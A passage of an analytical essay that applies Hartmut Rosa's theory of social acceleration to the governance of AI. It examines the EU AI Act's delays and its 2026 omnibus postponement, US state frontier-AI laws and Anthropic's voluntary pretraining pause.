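The political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, shares Rosa's worry and considers his theory the best of its kind, but says it lacks causal and empirical precision. Rosa does not say which part of his self-reinforcing circle, or which of the three forces behind it, comes first, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against him. Rosa does suggest that researchers treat the shortage of time as the starting point, since it leads people to develop faster technology.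 Van Kersbergen replies that this leaves the shortage itself unexplained. He gives technology the leading role, though not the only one.

Van Kersbergen's proposal describes SLOMODEMO, a five-year project at Aarhus University in Denmark. The project starts from the dilemma that governments can either bypass democratic procedures to decide quickly or respect them and risk solving problems too late. Van Kersbergen expects both choices to disappoint citizens. The researchers will study the years 2000 to 2024 in Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

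They first plan to build an index of social acceleration, because no existing dataset covers all three of Rosa's forms. Possible indicators include how long software stays in use, how many children live in non-traditional households, and how often people search Google for terms related to stress. The search data is a weaker indicator, because searches about stress may increase when people talk about it more openly, even if their lives are no faster.

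Van Kersbergen then wants to test whether laws become outdated sooner when society changes faster. His team will count new laws, amendments, decrees and, in some countries, court rulings on the labour market, education, the internet and AI. They will record whether each change updates an old law, repairs a recent one or deals with a new problem. This comes closer to testing Rosa's claim than measuring how long bills take, but the results will need careful interpretation, because a parliament that amends a law every two years may be either failing to keep up or keeping up well.

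The project also includes experiments that could test what Casquete infers from surveys. In one, citizens and local politicians read about a gene-editing method that cures a fatal disease but has unknown long-term risks. Some read that the disease affects a small number of people, others that the number is rising rapidly. Some also read that checking for side effects will take one year, others that it will take four. The researchers then ask whether the government should bypass normal democratic procedures to allow the treatment. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, if people who read the more urgent version agree more often, the urgency must have caused the difference.

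The website of Aarhus University's *Slow-Motion Democracy* project does not list any findings yet. According to the site, the researchers do not assume that slowness is a flaw, since it is sometimes deliberate and valuable. The project's data begin in 2000, so even clear results would not test Rosa's belief that politics kept pace with society until about the 1970s.

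## The argument applied to governing AI

Rosa's own remarks on AI concern human judgment, so others have had to apply his argument about speed to AI. The most detailed attempt is *Sobre los diferentes ritmos del derecho y la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), by the Valencia philosopher César Ortega-Esquembre. He argues that the European Union regulated AI too late, and that this was inevitable because lawmaking and AI research move at such different speeds.

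The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a strategy for AI in April 2018. Ortega-Esquembre considers this the first document in which the Commission systematically addressed the need for legal rules. A white paper followed on 19 February 2020 and was open to public comment until 14 June. After reading 1,215 contributions, the Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, banning some, such as social scoring by public authorities, and attaching conditions to others, such as software that decides who qualifies for social benefits.

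When the EU proposed its AI law in April 2021, AI was 65 years old, counting from Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems. Ortega-Esquembre thinks it would be unfair to count from 1956, because research slumped in the 1970s and again between 1987 and 1993. But he finds it striking that the boom since then went ahead without any legal framework. He treats the proposal as the beginning of legislation, but the law bound nobody until 2024, so the EU was later than he says.

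He attributes the delay to three steps that lawmakers cannot skip. First, the public has to recognize that a matter needs a law. Legislators then have to learn enough about the technology, for instance by appointing expert commissions. Finally, they have to agree on the law's content and scope. He bases this on Habermas's two-track model and thinks nobody can speed up these steps at will.

Laws usually come after the things they regulate, so Ortega-Esquembre does not regard every lag as harmful. He considers a lag pathological only when it is so large that the market regulates instead, with supply and demand settling what companies may do. Rosa never specified how much delay is too much, but with this test researchers can at least look at who makes the decisions while there is no law.

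Ortega-Esquembre doubts that companies and civil society could govern AI much faster by writing their own ethical rules. This would save the time parliament needs to pass a law, but people would still have to notice the problem, understand the technology and argue about what is right. He also agrees with Habermas that morality needs the support of law, partly because people who know what is right do not always do it.

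### By what standard was the EU late?

Ortega-Esquembre shows that the EU lagged behind AI, but not that the lag was pathological. He never says when the EU should have acted. If the delay is measured from a technology's invention, almost every law is late. It could also be measured from when many people begin to use the technology, or from when it first does serious harm, and the answer would then differ between facial recognition, credit scoring and chatbots. He also doesn't apply his own test. He writes that the market may take over when the gap is too wide, but gives no example of an AI system that the market regulated.

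Some law also already applied to AI during the boom. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about people if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Ortega-Esquembre mentions the regulation but reports the European Commission's view that AI needed a law of its own. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission still calls the protection under existing law "insufficient", because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to tell whether the software treated her unfairly. This is a real weakness, but employers must still obey existing law, so the market alone does not regulate their use of AI.

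In a footnote, Ortega-Esquembre mentions a counterexample he credits to two colleagues. Legislators banned human cloning although the technology for it does not seem to exist yet. They did have a warning, since scientists had announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a ban on cloning human beings for signature in January 1998.

Rosa uses cloning to illustrate the opposite, a law that new techniques make obsolete before parliament has passed it. Both can happen, because a ban on creating a cloned child holds whatever method scientists use, whereas a law that permits particular laboratory methods goes out of date when those methods change. Cloning was also easier to ban because no industry depended on it.

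The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Its first bans, including the one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025 as planned. The requirements for high-risk systems, which depend on detailed technical standards, still do not apply.

### The AI Act after 2023

The EU was still negotiating the law when Ortega-Esquembre wrote, so later events allow a harder test than he could make. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added one during the negotiations.

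Rosa's argument implies that technology will change while lawmakers deliberate, as it did here. But the slow procedure also helped, because a law passed within a year of the proposal would have had no specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT, and the EU would soon have had to amend it.

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Most of its rules were to apply later, in stages. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing some of them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In EU jargon, an omnibus is a law that amends existing laws to simplify them. The table shows how the final version changed the timetable.

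| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and seven other practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on generating sexual images of people without their consent | none | 2 December 2026 |

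The high-risk rules were delayed largely because the official standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write them by April 2025. The organizations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

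The first high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal of April 2021. Slightly more than half of that time falls after the EU published the law, so parliamentary debate cannot be the main cause of the delay. Germany's stimulus package of 2009 followed a similar pattern. Rosa could point out that engineers on a standards committee also need time to argue until they agree. His speed limit would then apply to every body that decides by discussion, elected or not.

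### Falling behind or hurrying?

The omnibus moved fast, taking 247 days from proposal to publication, compared with 1,178 for the original act. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. In the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister said the omnibus proved that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed", though it mostly postponed rules the EU had already adopted.

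The Commission saved some of the time by shortening consultation. Its call for evidence on its package of digital laws lasted four weeks and drew 513 responses, whereas the public had almost seventeen weeks to comment on the white paper in 2020. The Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls the consultations "quite brief" and reports that not everyone found the changes technical. Consumer and civil society groups objected to several of them. It matters to job applicants whether the rules for the software that sorts them apply in 2026 or at the end of 2027. However, the Commission had already asked about simplification in three consultations in the spring of 2025, which drew 718 responses, and Parliament and Council then spent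 seven months on the proposal.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has criticized the Commission for similar shortcuts in other cases. The ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) covers proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had called them urgent and skipped impact assessments and public consultations. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. The ombudsman found maladministration and warned that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that anything could qualify if its leaders decided so.

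Three researchers at the Brussels School of Governance count ten omnibus proposals that skipped the usual requirements. In GreenDeal-NET's *Speed vs. Legitimacy in EU Policymaking*, they argue that policymakers don't have to choose between speed and legitimacy. They would allow fast procedures for technical revisions and for emergencies defined in advance, with a simplified impact assessment and at least ten days for the public to send evidence. But ten days is very little for a small organization that has to consult its members, so some of the trade-off remains.

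The EU hurried on AI because it had fallen behind its own timetable. Legislators had chosen the August 2026 deadline themselves, and no new AI model forced them to postpone it. This is closer to the self-imposed time pressure Markus Müller describes than to Rosa's account.

The ban on sexual images fits Rosa's argument better. The Commission had not proposed it, and legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. This was situational politics, but the ban was in force little more than a year after the Commission published the omnibus, so legislators who react to events do not always act too late.

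In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the EU has only given itself more time. She says the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, a faster parliament would still have passed a flawed law.

The postponement comes closer to the pathology Ortega-Esquembre describes than any example in his article. Until December 2027, employers who sort applications with AI must obey data protection and discrimination law, but otherwise they largely decide for themselves how carefully to test their software. However, the market took over because the EU suspended part of a law it already had, as business groups had asked, and not because parliament was too slow to pass one. Explaining that decision requires knowing who has influence in Brussels, and a theory of speed is of little help there.

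### American states and a company's own pause

Several American states have regulated the most advanced AI models more quickly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

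These laws exist while the models they cover are still in use, so deliberation is not always too slow for AI. Schäfer's idea of a democratic archive helps to explain the speed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after a long public fight, and signed SB 53 a year later, when the arguments were familiar. But the states also saved time by attempting less. The AI Act covers uses ranging from exam grading to surgery, whereas these laws apply to a handful of companies and let them write much of their safety frameworks themselves. By Ortega-Esquembre's test, the states have taken back only part of the work of regulation.

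A company can also slow down without any law. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted the delay.

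Anthropic's pause is awkward for Ortega-Esquembre's doubts about self-regulation, because the company's managers already understood the technology and could act faster than a parliament without waiting for public opinion. But they could act that fast only because they skipped the public argument that makes a decision democratic, and they can reverse the pause in the same way. By his own test, the pause is a symptom of the problem, since a company decided how fast a technology should develop.

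Anthropic's training delay also achieved little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Rosa's theory would predict this, because competitors keep going when one company pauses. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so the estimate does not show how much a full stop, or a pause by all companies, would achieve.

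### The older pacing problem

Many people who think AI moves too fast for the law don't need Rosa's argument to support that view. Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem, and Gary Marchant and his co-editors devoted a 2011 book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. This lag could occur in a dictatorship, or in a society where only technology was accelerating. Rosa's argument is specifically about democracies, and it implies that the gap keeps growing.

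Ortega-Esquembre's dates support the older claim. To support Rosa's claim, he would have to show that the law lags further behind AI than it did behind railways or the telephone, and he makes no such comparison.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes the same argument without drawing on Rosa. It cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these gains increase effective computing power twelve- to fifteenfold a year. In Rosa's terms, the figures measure technological acceleration, not the acceleration of social change. A twelvefold increase in effective computing power does not make a law on hiring software go out of date twelve times as fast.

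The centre complains that the AI Act took over three years to pass, but also fears that the EU's efforts may be "premature" and tie it to rules that do not fit how AI develops. These worries conflict, because a legislature that waits to learn more leaves people unprotected for longer. Kees van Kersbergen seems to see a similar conflict. In Aarhus BSS's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?*, he says that AI has sometimes leapt ahead before regulators began drafting a law. But he also cites AI regulation, along with the 140 executive orders of Donald Trump's first 100 days, as a reason not to treat slowness simply as a weakness. He does not say what slowness gained in the case of AI, though the chapter on general-purpose models that was added to the Act would be a good example.

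### Impatient citizens and faster tools

Elise Morrison, a doctoral student at Cambridge, draws on Rosa in her Engelsberg Ideas essay *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* She calls AI "the ultimate technology of speed" and blames the public, arguing that people used to getting everything at once lose patience with parliaments, and that politicians give them what they want because politics is a market like any other. She would therefore like a political culture that makes the case for patience.

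Rosa would put less weight on attitudes, since he regards acceleration as a structural requirement. Public impatience also doesn't easily explain the AI omnibus. Niestadt reports that business representatives asked the Commission to revise the timetable for high-risk systems, while the citizens and campaign groups who responded saw no need for this. Respondents are not typical of the public, but in this case the demand for quick action came from businesses, which wanted more time.

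Van Kersbergen and the political scientist Barbara Vis had already discussed the mismatch in 2022 and considered digital government as a response. Online forms and automated checks can help officials carry out a law faster, but they would not help members of parliament agree on one. Faster implementation could still make a large difference, since much of the AI Act's delay came after the vote.

Some authors hope that AI could also help with that. In a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hakuzimana, Adekoya and Kubiak recommend tools that let large numbers of people deliberate online. One is Pol.is, where participants vote on one another's short statements and software identifies the statements that opposing groups accept. The review contains no test of whether this makes decisions faster or better. Hakuzimana and colleagues also concede that digital tools can overload people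 with information and encourage hasty reactions and superficial deliberation.

Software could probably have sorted the 1,215 comments on the white paper in minutes, but the organizations that wrote them would still have needed weeks to consult their members. A good summary can save citizens reading time, though on Rosa's view of democracy they still have to think over what others say. AI may also give them more to read by making comments easier to write. Rosa's e-mail example shows how quickly people can use up the time they save.

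Developers also use AI to speed up their own work. Even if AI halved the time a parliament needs to pass a law, the parliament would catch up with the companies it regulates only if AI sped up its work more than theirs.
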